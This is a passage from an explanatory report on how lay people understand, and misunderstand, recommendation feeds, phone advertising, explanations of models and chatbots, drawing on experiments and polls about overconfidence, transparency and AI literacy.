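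Participants who knew which pilot was flying guessed correctly on about 68 per cent of the human landings and 59 per cent of the AI's. Since 60 per cent of the landings succeeded, they would have done slightly better with the AI by guessing "success" every time. When the AI was going to fail, they were right 54 per cent of the time, which is close to chance. Hiding the pilot's identity made little difference, so the AI's flying style probably made its landings harder to predict. People tended to steady the craft above the target and then descend, while the AI often came down outside the flags and slid in sideways. Participants did not notice that they were worse at predicting the AI. Better players were more confident in their predictions but no more accurate for either pilot.

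The study involved one simple game and one small AI, so the exact gap may not hold for other systems. But it does identify a weakness in lay prediction. People often predict what others will do by imagining what they would do themselves, which is least reliable when a system reaches the same results in a different way.

### Do feeds push politics and junk?

Many people believe that ranking posts for engagement fills their feeds with politics and junk. In *How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior in an election campaign?*, Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023) tested this on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 American election, in cooperation with Meta, which owns both. For three months, a randomly chosen group of consenting users saw the newest posts first, while a control group kept the normal ranked feed.

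UT Austin's *First Findings Shed Light on Role of Social Media Algorithms* reports that people with the ranked feed spent 73 per cent more time a day on the platforms than the average American user, compared with 37 per cent more for people with the chronological feed. But the chronological feed showed more political content and more content from untrustworthy sources. On Facebook, the share from untrustworthy sources was more than two-thirds higher, according to Tech Policy Press' *A Primer on the Meta 2020 US Election Research Studies*.

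In *Mark Zuckerberg Wants You To Think That His Algorithms are All-Powerful*, Munger argues that this is unsurprising, since most people would rather look at almost anything than political media, and politics gets platforms into trouble. The popular belief was right about two other things, as the ranked feed showed more uncivil posts and more content from politically like-minded sources (53.7 per cent of Facebook content, against 48.1 per cent in the chronological feed).

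The result on untrustworthy news depends on when the experiment took place. Bagchi, Menczer and colleagues (2024) point out in *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?* that Meta made 63 emergency changes to Facebook's ranking around the election to limit false claims of voter fraud. Guess and colleagues did not report these changes, although their control group was using the altered feed. In a different set of Facebook data, Bagchi and colleagues found that the share of news views going to untrustworthy sources fell by about 24 per cent in that period.

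As a rough calculation, if the chronological feed showed 100 untrustworthy posts, the ranked feed showed 59, because its share was 40.9 per cent lower. If the emergency changes had already cut the ranked figure by 24 per cent, Facebook's ordinary ranking would have shown about 78 (59 ÷ 0.76), which is 22 per cent fewer than the chronological feed rather than 41 per cent fewer. The true correction may be smaller, since the experiment began almost six weeks before the election and the two studies measured untrustworthiness differently.

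It is also unclear how much untrustworthy content matters to most people. *Untrustworthy Sources on Facebook and Instagram in 2020* (2026) found, using data on all active adult users in the United States, that the average user saw little from such sources and that exposure was concentrated in a small group. Cutting what participants saw from these sources by about 70 per cent for several months had no measurable effect on many outcomes.

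Switching off ranking for one person does not undo its effects on everyone else. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) notes that a chronological feed still carries posts that friends found through the algorithm and shared. The algorithm may also have recommended many of the accounts a person follows. Munger adds that people who post adapt to what gets a response, which an experiment on individual readers cannot detect. The belief that ranking has made social media as a whole more political could therefore be true even if the belief about one person's feed is false.

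The belief is more accurate on X. For *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) paid American users to stay on either the ranked or the chronological feed for seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 completed the study. For some participants, a browser extension collected the first 100 posts they would see under each setting.

| Share of posts on X | Chronological feed | Ranked feed |
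|---|---|---|
| Political content | 46.5% | 50.2% |
| Conservative content | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal content | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
| From news organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

The share of political posts rose by only a few percentage points, and entertainment rose by more. The biggest change was that more than half the posts from news organisations disappeared, which isn't really what people mean when they say an algorithm pushes politics.

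Moving to the ranked feed also shifted some opinions. Among chronological-feed users, 25.2 per cent of those switched to the ranked feed thought the criminal investigations into Donald Trump were unacceptable, against 19.6 per cent of those who stayed on the chronological feed. Party loyalty and hostility towards the other side did not change. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who had been using the ranked feed. Gauthier and colleagues think this is because the ranked feed leads people to follow conservative activists, whose posts they still see after the algorithm is switched off. The researchers acknowledge that people who had chosen the chronological feed may differ in other ways from those who had not.

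This may also explain why the 2020 experiment, which only switched ranking off, found no detectable effect on political attitudes. Removing the algorithm for long-standing users cannot show how it affected them when they first encountered it.

So the claim that engagement ranking pushes politics was false of Facebook in late 2020 and mildly true of X in 2023. The effect depends on what a company chooses to reward, and the company can change that. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) supports the same point. It tested five alternative rankings on Facebook, X and Reddit, four of them designed to reduce polarisation, and its subtitle describes the result as reducing polarisation without sacrificing engagement.

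A regulator who took the popular belief literally might order platforms to show posts in date order. On Facebook in 2020, that would have shown people more political content and more untrustworthy content. The worry behind the belief is sounder, because a private company was deciding for its own reasons what millions of people saw during an election. Bagchi and colleagues report that the timing and exact effects of most of the 63 changes are still not public, and that some Facebook employees say the company withdrew the safeguards to increase growth. A regulator worried about that kind of control would ask platforms to disclose major ranking changes, which a date-order rule would not require.

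### Is the phone listening?

Many people are sure that their phones listen to their conversations to choose advertisements. Somebody talks about kayaks over dinner and sees an advertisement for kayaks the next day.

*Panoptispy* (Pan, Ren and colleagues, 2018) examined more than 17,000 Android apps for evidence that phones secretly listen to their users. The researchers ran about 9,000 of the apps with a program that pressed the buttons automatically, and inspected the data the phones sent out. They found no app that secretly switched on the microphone and sent off the sound. In 2019 the mobile security company Wandera ran a more direct test. It played pet food advertisements to one pair of phones for half an hour a day while an identical pair sat in a silent room. After three days, no pet food advertisements had appeared on the phones, and neither their data use nor their battery use had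 jumped.

These tests make routine eavesdropping unlikely but can't rule it out. A program pressing buttons may not trigger everything that a human user would, and a search for audio files would miss speech that the phone had already turned into text. Later events have sustained the suspicion. In 2023 and 2024 the news site 404 Media reported that Cox Media Group had advertised a service called "Active Listening" that supposedly targeted people by what their devices overheard. Cox denied listening to any conversations. In 2025 Apple agreed to pay $95 million to settle a lawsuit over recordings that its voice assistant, Siri, had made after switching on by accident. Apple denied wrongdoing and said that it had never used Siri data for marketing. Neither case showed that advertisers in general use microphones to choose whom to target.

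The theory survives because it seems to predict well, for much the same reason as the retweet theory does. What people talk about is correlated with what they search for, where they go, what they buy and what their friends are doing. Perhaps the friend who brought up kayaks had been looking at them online that afternoon, and both phones were in the same house. An advertiser with that information doesn't need to hear the conversation. People also remember the advertisement that matched a conversation and forget the many that didn't.

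The theory that phones eavesdrop on their users is wrong about the mechanism, but the concern behind it is real, since companies hold enough data about people to produce the same effects without listening. While looking for audio recording, the Northeastern researchers found that a few apps were doing something similar by recording video of the user's screen and sending it to another company.

Misunderstanding how advertisements are targeted can hurt people as users, complainants and voters. A user who turns off microphone access but leaves location tracking on has protected very little. If a complainant alleges secret recording, the company can truthfully deny it, and the matter may end there. A voter may support a ban on eavesdropping for advertising, which companies that don't eavesdrop could accept without changing anything. All three would do better to ask which data led to a particular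 advertisement, because that question is useful even if they are wrong about the microphone.

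## Why people overrate what they understand

Unlike the participants in the experiment with 25 feeds, users of real feeds rarely learn whether their predictions were right, so they can believe a wrong theory for years and still feel that they know how the feed works. A closely related mistake is the illusion of explanatory depth, in which people think they can explain more than they can. *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* gives the example of a person who tries to explain how a toilet works and is surprised by how hard it is.

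The illusion matters for oversight because people who think they understand a system have little reason to ask about it. For example, a job applicant who is sure that an employer's software "just looks for keywords" will put more keywords in the next application, while one who admits to not knowing how it works is more likely to ask the employer what the software scores.

### Rate, explain, rate again

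*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes how Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil measured the illusion in 2002. They taught participants to use a seven-point scale, with examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding. Participants rated how well they understood 48 things, such as zips and can openers. They then wrote step-by-step explanations of how four of these worked, answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated their understanding again.

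People rated their understanding of how things work lower after trying to explain them. For example, someone might rate their understanding of zips at 5, write that the slider pushes the teeth together, get stuck on why the teeth stay together, and lower the rating to 3. People overestimated their understanding of mechanisms more than their knowledge of facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta, so general overconfidence doesn't fully explain the illusion. Later studies also found it in experts and children.

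Chromik, Eiband and colleagues (2021), in *I Think I Get Your Point, AI!*, summarise four likely causes of this overconfidence. People remember seeing a thing and mistake that for remembering how it works. They can name its parts, so they assume they know what the parts do. They don't know what a complete explanation would look like, whereas anyone can tell whether they have named a capital city. And they seldom practise explaining things. All four causes apply to algorithms, especially the second. Many people can say that a feed "runs on engagement" without knowing which signals count or how much.

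Frequent use may add to the problem. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* suggests that people confuse knowing how to operate a device with knowing its mechanism, partly because the same words describe both. Someone who asks "How does this work?" while connecting a phone to a speaker wants instructions, not an account of radio waves. A person who uses a chatbot every day may feel knowledgeable about it simply because they are practised at operating it.

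It is less clear what people learn when their ratings fall. Meyers et al. (2023), in *Broad effects of shallow understanding*, found that explaining one thing also lowered people's ratings of their understanding of unrelated things. If struggling to explain a zip makes someone less sure about can openers, the drop can't come only from discovering a gap in what they know about zips. Asking people to explain how a feed works might therefore make them less confident overall without showing them which of their beliefs about it is wrong.

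Keil (2010) is still fairly hopeful in *The Feasibility of Folk Science*. He describes lay explanations as coarse, inconsistent and full of gaps, but suspects that scientists' own understanding may not be so different. Science succeeds anyway because scientists learn to draw on what others know. The public could do the same with AI by relying on people who have studied a system, as long as the public recognises when it needs help. The illusion of explanatory depth makes people less likely to recognise this.

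### A stricter standard for machines

People also overrate their understanding of other people's decisions. In five experiments with 2,699 participants, *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge, 2021) found that people overestimated how well they understood doctors' medical decisions. They therefore thought they understood a doctor's decisions better than an algorithm's, which made them more reluctant to use the algorithm. Something similar may happen in hospital pharmacies. In *The effect of subjective understanding on patients’ trust in AI*, patients felt they understood an AI service for preparing intravenous drugs less well than a human one, and trusted it less.

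Refusing a program that examines photographs of moles because it is a black box looks like a double standard. A patient can't see what goes on in a dermatologist's head when the dermatologist examines a mole, either.

One reply is that algorithms deserve stricter treatment because of their scale. Suppose a dermatologist misjudges one mole in 100 because of a bad habit. If she examines 2,000 moles a year, she makes 20 mistakes, and her patients can get a second opinion from someone without the habit. A program with the same fault that examines two million moles makes 20,000 mistakes, and the second opinion may come from the same program.

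Scale is a good reason to test algorithms more strictly. It also makes them easier to test, since researchers can run a program on thousands of old cases and check the answers, which would be impractical with a dermatologist. But scale doesn't justify trusting a doctor because patients wrongly think they understand the doctor's reasoning, or trusting a program because it now feels familiar.

Cadario and colleagues found that brief explanations made people feel they understood the algorithm better and made them more willing to use it, and the effect held in a test of Google advertisements for a skin cancer app (14,013 people). This helps patients if the app is accurate, as medical AI often is. But a company with a poor app could presumably use the same technique, and patients would feel just as well informed.

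### What people do with the workings

Transparency seems like a natural remedy, because people who could see how a system reaches its results might replace their imagined understanding with a real one.

Chromik and colleagues tested a popular kind of explanation on people without technical training, 40 in supervised sessions and 107 online. Participants played private lenders and reviewed 16 loan requests, each with a computer's estimate of the risk that the borrower would miss a payment. Shading showed how far each detail, such as education or credit history, had raised or lowered the estimate. The shading was based on Shapley values, which divide the difference between one prediction and the average prediction among the inputs. If the average risk is 30 per cent and an applicant's is 50, the extra 20 points might consist of 15 for a bad credit record and 8 for having dependants, minus 3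 for education.

Participants felt they understood the model less after the researchers tested them on it. Each explanation covered one applicant, but the model combined 100 decision trees, so a detail that mattered a lot for one applicant might hardly matter for another. After seeing 16 explanations, participants could easily think they had learned how the model decided in general.

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (2018), Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Vaughan and colleagues ran four experiments in which 3,800 people estimated the prices of flats with a model's help. Everyone saw the same flats and the same predictions, but the researchers varied whether the model used two facts about a flat or eight, and whether participants could see its arithmetic. Anybody could follow the two-fact version, which added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then adjusted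 the total by a fixed amount.

People who could see this simple version were the best at predicting the model's prices. But they followed those prices no more closely than people given the version that used eight facts and hid its workings, even though everyone would have done better on ordinary flats by accepting the model's price. They were also no better at noticing its mistakes, and often worse.

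To test this, the researchers invented a flat with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model valued the bathrooms at $1,050,000 and the floor space at $726,000, which is absurd for a one-bedroom home. In the first experiment, people who could see the arithmetic corrected the inflated price less than people who could not.

| Experiment | Participants | What was different | Did visible arithmetic make people worse at correcting the model? |
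|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | New York prices | Yes |
| 2 | 750 | Prices scaled down to typical American levels | Yes |
| 3 | 1,000 | People estimated every price before they saw the model | No clear difference |
| 4 | 800 | Half received a warning that the flat was unusual | Yes without the warning; no clear difference with it |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues think the numbers on the screen distracted people from the flat's odd layout. They also suggest that people who could not see the arithmetic wrongly assumed the model would take the layout into account. These participants guessed that the model would give a lower price, and their own estimates were also lower and more sensible. As with the valve theory of thermostats, a false belief led to a better answer. The experiments covered only one simple model and one kind of decision, but they were large, and the effect appeared in three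 of the four.

Transparency can also lower people's confidence in ways that don't match the system's errors. For *I had a solid theory before but it's falling apart*, Springer and Whittaker (2018) built a meter that rated how positive a piece of writing was from its individual words. Some people saw only the meter, while others also saw each word coloured by the emotion the program assigned to it. One participant noticed that the program treated "thrilled" as very positive in "I was not thrilled".

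Seeing the coloured words made people think the meter less accurate when it agreed with their own view of their text, and more accurate when it disagreed. The increase was apparently because the colours at least let them see what the meter was meant to do. Without the colours, some people whose results seemed wrong decided that it was measuring how fast they typed. The colours' effect on trust was the reverse of what an overseer needs, which is more trust in right results and less in wrong ones. Still, the people whose trust fell had noticed a real weakness, because the program ignored context and was off by about 16 points out of 100 on average.

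### Controls that do nothing

Settings can give people a feeling of understanding too. Someone who moves a slider and sees the feed change has some reason to think they understand the slider. Vaccaro and colleagues tested this in *The Illusion of Control* (2018) by giving some people a slider that was supposed to adjust the popularity of the posts but actually put them in random order. People were more satisfied with a feed that had controls, whether or not the controls worked. They also often took responsibility when a feed did not behave as they expected. That may be the more worrying result for oversight, since people who blame themselves don't complain.

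The finding about satisfaction has not held up well. Hsu, Koshy and colleagues (2025), in *Placebo Effect of Control Settings in Feeds Are Not Always Strong*, tested a similar slider on 762 Americans from a panel of households recruited at random from a national list of addresses. Participants browsed a Twitter feed for 60 seconds with a working slider, a fake one, a button that swapped the top two threads, or no control at all. In 2018 the fake slider had raised satisfaction by about one point on a seven-point scale. This time the largest difference between any two groups was about 0.13 points, and the true difference could well have been zero. Only about 30 per cent of those with a slider used it, and they seemed slightly happier than the rest.

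Hsu and colleagues then recruited regular Twitter users and copied more of the original design, but the effect stayed small. They suggest that the 2018 study may have measured a real benefit, because it showed ten posts at a time and moving even a fake slider gave people something new to read. People in the later study could keep scrolling without touching the slider.

The later study also has weaknesses. Only 14.5 per cent of the people invited completed the survey, the researchers removed 662 of the 1,464 who did, and participants in the main experiment read posts on topics they had picked, not posts from their own feeds. But the original effect was large enough that it should have shown up anyway. The evidence that fake controls keep users content is therefore weak. The later study measured only satisfaction and feelings of control, so it did not test the older evidence that users blame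 themselves.

A setting that works can still mislead people about what it does. Hsu and colleagues recall that some Facebook users thought turning off "ads based on data from partners" would stop the company from tracking them, but it did not.

### Does AI literacy make people better judges of themselves?

One much-discussed study suggests that teaching people about AI may not cure their overconfidence. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser*, Fernandes, Villa and colleagues (2024) gave 246 Americans 20 logic problems from the American law school entrance test and required them to consult ChatGPT on each. They got about 13 right on average, compared with 9.5 for people who had taken the same test without help in an earlier study. But they thought they had got 16.5 right. They had predicted 16 before starting, so doing the problems without seeing the answers had not made their estimates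 more realistic. ChatGPT on its own averaged 13.65, slightly better than the people using it.

Participants did have some sense of which of their answers were right. In pairs of one right and one wrong answer from the same participant, the participant had been more confident in the right one about 62 per cent of the time, compared with the 50 per cent expected by chance.

People who reported more technical knowledge of AI overestimated their scores more. The correlation was only 0.21, so technical knowledge accounted for about 4 per cent of the variation in overestimation. Other parts of AI literacy, such as the ability to appraise AI critically, had no clear link with overestimation. People rated their own AI literacy, so the result may show only that those who think highly of their knowledge also think highly of their test scores. A second study, which paid its 452 participants for judging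 their scores accurately, found the same general pattern.

The experiment in *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026) gives some reason to distrust such self-ratings. A workshop improved how students handled a language model during a science task but barely changed how they rated their own abilities, and those ratings did not predict how well the students did. Fernandes and colleagues measured self-reported literacy, which may be rather different from literacy in practice.

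Working with AI does not always make people overconfident. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) compared 704 people in five groups, one of which had no AI. On a final test with a maximum score of six, every group underestimated its performance, by 0.93 points without AI and 0.53 with AI alone, and the differences between groups were small enough to be chance. *A Scoping Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition* (2026) reports small to moderate declines in how well people judge their own performance when they routinely hand work to AI, but a review of negative effects may leave out evidence of neutral or good ones.

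People can also be sincerely mistaken about how much they rely on AI. *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026) asked some people whether they would use AI for various simple tasks and gave the tasks to others. For five of the tasks, an average of 2.3 per cent predicted that they would use AI, but between 21 and 54 per cent of those who did the tasks used it. The researchers found no evidence that AI saved them time or effort.

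According to *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, learners are particularly prone to overestimate their understanding when someone explains something to them. This is a concern for AI literacy campaigns built around short videos. If a campaign asked viewers afterwards whether they now understood AI, their answers would probably be misleadingly positive. The campaign would do better to ask them to predict what a system will do or to find a mistake in its output.

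### Explanations that help

Some explanations do help people predict a system or catch its errors. In Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' experiments, showing people a simple model made it easier to predict, which fits the finding that people can predict a feed when its rule is available, compact and aligned. The same experiments suggest that people may catch more errors if they make their own estimate before seeing the machine's, so that they look properly at the case, or if they are warned plainly that a case is unusual. Such warnings improved people's estimates whether or not they could see the model's arithmetic.

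An explanation is also more useful if people can check it. *Cognitive transparency and trust calibration in explainable AI systems* reports that the benefit depends largely on whether an explanation lets users verify the output, and that explanations can otherwise raise confidence without improving judgement. If a chatbot tells a tenant that her landlord must repair the boiler and cites clause 9 of the lease, she can read the clause, whereas three fluent paragraphs on why it is sure would give her nothing to check. Sarkar (2024) argues that a language model's explanations of its own output don't reflect how it produced that output, but can still be valuable for prompting critical thinking. The clause would be useful to the tenant even if the chatbot hadn't used it to produce its answer.

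How much to show, and when, is harder to settle. In Springer and Whittaker's *Progressive Disclosure* (2018), users expected the version of the meter with coloured words to perform better, but changed their minds after trying it. The paper proposes starting with simple feedback and revealing more detail in stages. That may suit someone keeping a mood diary, but it suits an overseer less well because the simple stage works partly by hiding the system's possible errors.

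Detailed transparency can help people who have the time and skill to study it. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues knew which flats the model would misprice because they could see that it added $350,000 to its estimate for every bathroom, and they built their test around that number. Auditors who publish evidence of bias in a system look for weak points in much the same way. Their readers then need to understand only that a result is wrong, such as a very high price for a one-bedroom flat with three bathrooms.

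## What people believe about chatbots

A chatbot's mistakes are harder to spot than an absurd price for a one-bedroom flat, because its wrong answers are as fluent as its right ones. A chatbot answers questions somewhat like a search engine, but in ordinary sentences like a person, and many people reason about it as if it were one or the other.

### What people have heard and what they know

Awareness of AI has grown fast in the United States. Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,119 American adults in February 2026, and 48 per cent said they had heard or read a lot about AI, up from 26 per cent in 2022. The share who had heard at least a little about chatbots such as ChatGPT rose from 72 per cent in August 2024 to 87 per cent in the 2026 survey. About half of adults did not use chatbots. Another 18 per cent were extremely or very confident in their ability to use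 them, and 8 per cent had little or no confidence.

Pew also asked people what technology first came to mind when they thought of AI. Chatbots led with 29 per cent, followed by robots and science fiction with 8 per cent. Recommendation feeds were not among the answers given by at least 3 per cent, although they have shaped what people see for much longer. A voter who hears about a law on AI may therefore picture ChatGPT rather than the software that ranks posts or scores job applications.

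People can hear a lot about AI without knowing how it works. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* reports a survey of 5,154 adults in July 2026, in which 59 per cent said they understood the basics, up from 50 per cent in late 2024. Respondents then judged whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, and on average they got 48 per cent right. Guessing would do about as well, although the score is less damning if people could also answer "not sure". Among daily users, 82 per cent said they understood the basics, but they averaged only 49 per cent.

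The Rutgers researcher Katherine Ognyanova concludes that using AI seems to increase confidence much faster than knowledge. The survey can't establish that, since confident people may be more likely to use AI in the first place, but heavy use is clearly a poor sign of knowledge. A Future of Life Institute poll of 2,000 Americans (2025) is consistent with this. Frequent users and self-described experts often had views on AI development closer to those of people who scored low on a knowledge test than to those of high scorers. The institute campaigns for caution about advanced AI and described the high scorers' scepticism as healthy, so its idea of knowledge may not be neutral.

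### How a chatbot produces an answer

*Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) explains how models are trained on text. The developer splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position, the model gives every possible next token a probability, and the penalty is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next. The penalty is about 0.7 if that probability was 50 per cent and 4.6 if it was 1 per cent. After enough training to reduce these penalties, the parameters hold patterns rather than a table of sentences, although models can still reproduce some passages word for word.

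Next the developer trains the model on examples of instructions with good responses. People then compare responses, and the developer uses their preferences to steer the model towards answers they rate as helpful, honest or harmless. Both of these stages change the parameters that the first stage set. The developer then freezes the parameters, so talking to the chatbot does not alter the model.

Suppose the tenant with the broken boiler asks how long her landlord has to fix it, and the answer so far is "Your landlord must repair the boiler within". The model might give the next token a 55 per cent chance of being "24" (hours), 25 per cent "a" (as in "a reasonable time"), 10 per cent "48" and 10 per cent "14" (days). The software picks one at random according to those chances, adds it to the text and runs the model again for the next token.

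A setting called temperature changes the odds. At a temperature of 0.5, the software squares each probability and rescales the results to add up to 100 per cent, which raises "24" to about 79 per cent and cuts "14" to under 3. If the software still picks "14", the rest of the answer may well explain the 14-day rule as smoothly as it would have explained the 24-hour one. Many newer models generate a long stretch of working before the answer, which gives them a chance to correct such a mistake.

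Companies build a product around the model. They add hidden instructions to each conversation, and the product may store notes from earlier chats or let the model use tools. For a web search, the model generates a query, and the software runs it and adds the results to the model's input. The model then produces its answer token by token, as it does without a search.

### Four theories of ChatGPT

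In August 2025 the Searchlight Institute, an American think tank, and Tavern Research polled 2,301 adults. One question asked what a tool like ChatGPT is doing when it responds to a prompt. *How do people think AI works?* (2026) analysed the full data.

| Answer | Share | What is right about it |
|---|---|---|
| It looks up the exact answer in a database | 45% | Some products search the web before answering |
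| It guesses which words should come next, based on learned patterns | 28% | This describes the output step |
| It follows a script of prewritten responses | 21% | Companies write hidden instructions, and training can make refusals sound alike |
| A human in the background writes each answer | 6% | People's ratings helped to train the model |

The poll counted only the second answer as correct. With four options, people guessing at random would have picked it 25 per cent of the time. Among regular users, 27 per cent picked it, no better than everyone else, and 44 per cent chose the database.

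The belief that a chatbot looks up its answers is wrong for one that answers from its parameters alone, because there is no entry to find. It is about half right for one that searches the web, which still composes its answer and can misstate the page it cites. The poll offered no option that combined searching with generating, so some of the 45 per cent may have chosen the option closest to what they had seen on their screens.

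*How do people think AI works?* argues that people who think chatbots look up their answers will trust those answers too much. The belief may do more harm to someone complaining about an answer than to someone relying on it. Suppose a chatbot falsely tells people that a local plumber was convicted of fraud. If he asks the company to correct his entry in the database, it can truthfully reply that no such entry exists. He would do better to save the answer and ask whether the chatbot had searched the web. If it had, the mistake may be on a page that somebody can correct. Otherwise, the company would have to block the claim or change the model. A voter with the same belief might support a law requiring companies to check their databases for errors, which would do nothing about claims the model made up.

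People who think a chatbot follows a script are likely to blame the wrong decision when it gives an offensive answer. They may assume an employee wrote and approved it, which the company can easily deny. They are still right to hold the company responsible, because it chose the training and the hidden instructions. Fewer people believe that a human writes the replies, and that belief probably harms users least, since it would make them careful about what they type.

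The "correct" answer, "just autocomplete", can mislead too. As Lin points out, it treats the way developers train a model as a full description of what the finished system can do. Predicting text well can take much more than grammar. The best guess at the number after "Total" on a restaurant bill is the sum of the prices above it, so training favours a model that can add. When the model has tools, its next words may also be a command that sends an email or runs a program. "It only predicts the next word" gives a user a good reason to check facts, but it may persuade a voter that chatbots can't do anything important enough to regulate, in which case the database theory might mislead that voter less.

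The same poll asked how AI systems learn to write. Thirty-nine per cent chose the answer it counted as correct, that they read huge amounts of text. A third believed programmers had written rules for writing, which is wrong about language models but true of many older programs. Another 23 per cent believed people had typed in answers to millions of questions. The poll counted this as wrong, but developers do use written answers to sample questions in the second stage of training.

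### Knowing that it makes things up

People are better at predicting chatbots' errors than at explaining how chatbots work. For *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence*, Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) surveyed 2,519 American adults in October 2025. 74.4 per cent agreed that an AI's answer might be wrong even when it is definitive, and 67.6 per cent rejected the claim that an AI connected to the internet never makes things up. The correct responses were to agree with the first statement and reject the second, so a habit of agreeing with survey statements can't explain both results.

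In the Searchlight poll, 72 per cent of respondents chose a wrong explanation of how chatbots work, and in the other poll 74.4 per cent knew that chatbots can be confidently wrong. If the two polls reached similar publics, at least 46 per cent of people must have held a false theory and still known this. Knowing that answers can be wrong is enough for a user deciding whether to check one.

People appear less informed when polls ask about vocabulary. In the Searchlight poll, 51 per cent knew that a "hallucination" is something the AI has made up, while 21 per cent thought it meant the AI was creating images in its mind and 18 per cent thought it meant too many questions had overwhelmed the AI. YouGov found that 34 per cent of Americans knew what "LLM" stands for. But people can double-check a chatbot's medical advice without knowing either term.

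People may not be able to find the errors they expect. In a poll of 1,036 adults for AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026*, only 20 per cent said it was easy to verify whether information from AI is accurate. Eom and colleagues found that 18 per cent of the people they surveyed believed an AI will always tell the truth if the prompt is well written, which would lead them to blame themselves for false answers.

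All these polls are American. The nearest evidence from elsewhere comes from *Action, Ease & Personalization*, a study by CNTI, a research centre on news and technology. CNTI interviewed 53 weekly chatbot users in India and the United States in October 2025. One Indian interviewee called chatbots "nothing but a library", picking up information that people had stored. Many Indian interviewees saw chatbots as neutral collectors of facts and used them to escape biased news media, although the models learn partly from those media.

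Interviewees in both countries treated links as proof, according to CNTI's *Where Information Comes From*. They assumed that the chatbot had "read" its sources and would report them accurately, and few clicked through. One American saw no need to, because "you can always double check if you want to". People did check answers when the stakes were high or when the answer clashed with what they already thought, though the second habit misses errors that fit their existing views. Their most common method was to ask another chatbot, which is a weak test because two models trained on much the same text can make the same mistake.

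Well over half recalled getting a wrong answer from a chatbot, but they gently corrected it and carried on. They were less patient with news outlets.

### Misconceptions about memory and training

Lin separates three places where a chatbot can hold information: the parameters, the text of the current conversation, and any separate store that the product keeps. People confuse them, thinking that the chatbot remembers everything about them or that it remembers nothing. A user who tells a chatbot that its dosage advice is wrong, and gets an apology, may think it has learned. But the correction usually affects only that conversation. The parameters have not changed, so the next person may get the same advice. The company may use saved conversations to train a later model, but the user can't count on that. Believing that the chatbot remembers nothing leads people to share private details that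 the company keeps.

Lin also lists the misconception that safety training is a removable filter over a neutral core. Some products do have separate filters, but the training itself changes the model throughout. A voter who believes the misconception might support a law requiring companies to offer a version with the values switched off. But removing the training would change what the model can do as well as what it refuses, and the remaining model would still reflect the text it had learned from.

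The idea that a chatbot is the average of the internet mostly helps companies. If a chatbot gives bland or slanted answers, the company can say that this is what people write online. But the same model can produce very different text depending on the prompt and the settings, so the style of its answers is partly the company's choice, and a complainant can challenge that choice. The idea that models only copy their training data helps a writer whose book comes out word for word, but a writer whose argument the chatbot paraphrases may wrongly conclude that there is nothing to object to.

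Lin does not measure how common these beliefs are, and some are probably more common among professionals than among the public. He finds signs of them in academic publishers' rules on AI, including an unqualified statement that language models cannot replicate human creative and critical thinking. CNTI makes a similar mistake when it corrects its interviewees for saying that chatbots "think". It explains that chatbots answer from patterns and algorithms, not reasoning, which draws a conclusion about their abilities from a difference in how they work.

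### Machines, tools or companions

The way people describe chatbots affects what mental capacities others think chatbots have. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2026), Chen, Kim and colleagues assigned 470 Americans without expertise in AI to one of four groups. Three groups each watched a different video, under five minutes long, that presented language models as machines, tools or companions, and the fourth watched no video. Participants then rated on a seven-point scale to what extent language models have each of 40 capacities, such as remembering things, having intentions or feeling tired.

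| Average rating out of 7 | Companion video | Other three groups |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive capacities | 5.00 | 4.47 |
| Emotional capacities | 2.15 | 1.62 |
| Bodily capacities | 1.14 | 1.12 |

Even the companion group rated the models low on emotions, so the video shifted people's views without convincing them that the models have feelings. It didn't make them more trusting either. Those who saw the tool video trusted the models' output most, at 4.77 against 4.31 for the companion group. Watching any of the videos made people more confident in their judgements of what the models could do.

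Nine months later the researchers repeated the experiment with 604 people and added a test of behaviour. The companion video had the same effect on beliefs. Participants also answered eight obscure factual questions with help from a fictitious system called Theta. Some of Theta's answers were wrong, and some contradicted themselves. According to one answer, people can dive at the sunken city of Port Royal and the authorities have banned diving there.

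People gave the same answer as Theta about 75 per cent of the time, whichever video they had seen. They followed wrong answers at least as often as right ones, but they did notice contradictions. Agreement fell from 85 per cent for consistent answers to 62 per cent for inconsistent ones, and those who had watched the machine video agreed with 57 per cent of the inconsistent answers. Understanding chatbots as machines therefore seems to help people catch errors visible in the text, but not factual errors. The study tested one short message and questions with nothing at stake, so repeated messages might have a larger effect.

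Many chatbots now display a passage of "thinking" before they answer. In *Watching AI Think*, by Cox, Martin-Lise and colleagues (2026), people described a personal problem to a chatbot. One version displayed a five-second statement promising empathy, another displayed one promising expert guidance, and a third displayed no statement. All three generated their advice in the same way, but people found the first warmer and the second more competent and trustworthy. The statements seemed to show the chatbot's workings but gave no information about how it had arrived at its advice.

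People who see intentions in a chatbot are sometimes partly right. In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* (2026), 22 people talked for a month to a chatbot named Day without knowing its instructions, which the researchers then revealed in stages. Participants saw more intention in the chatbot when it kept pressing them to go deeper into their feelings. The conversations did follow a design, but it came from the researchers. When a commercial chatbot seems to want to keep a user talking, the relevant question is what the company trained or instructed it to do.

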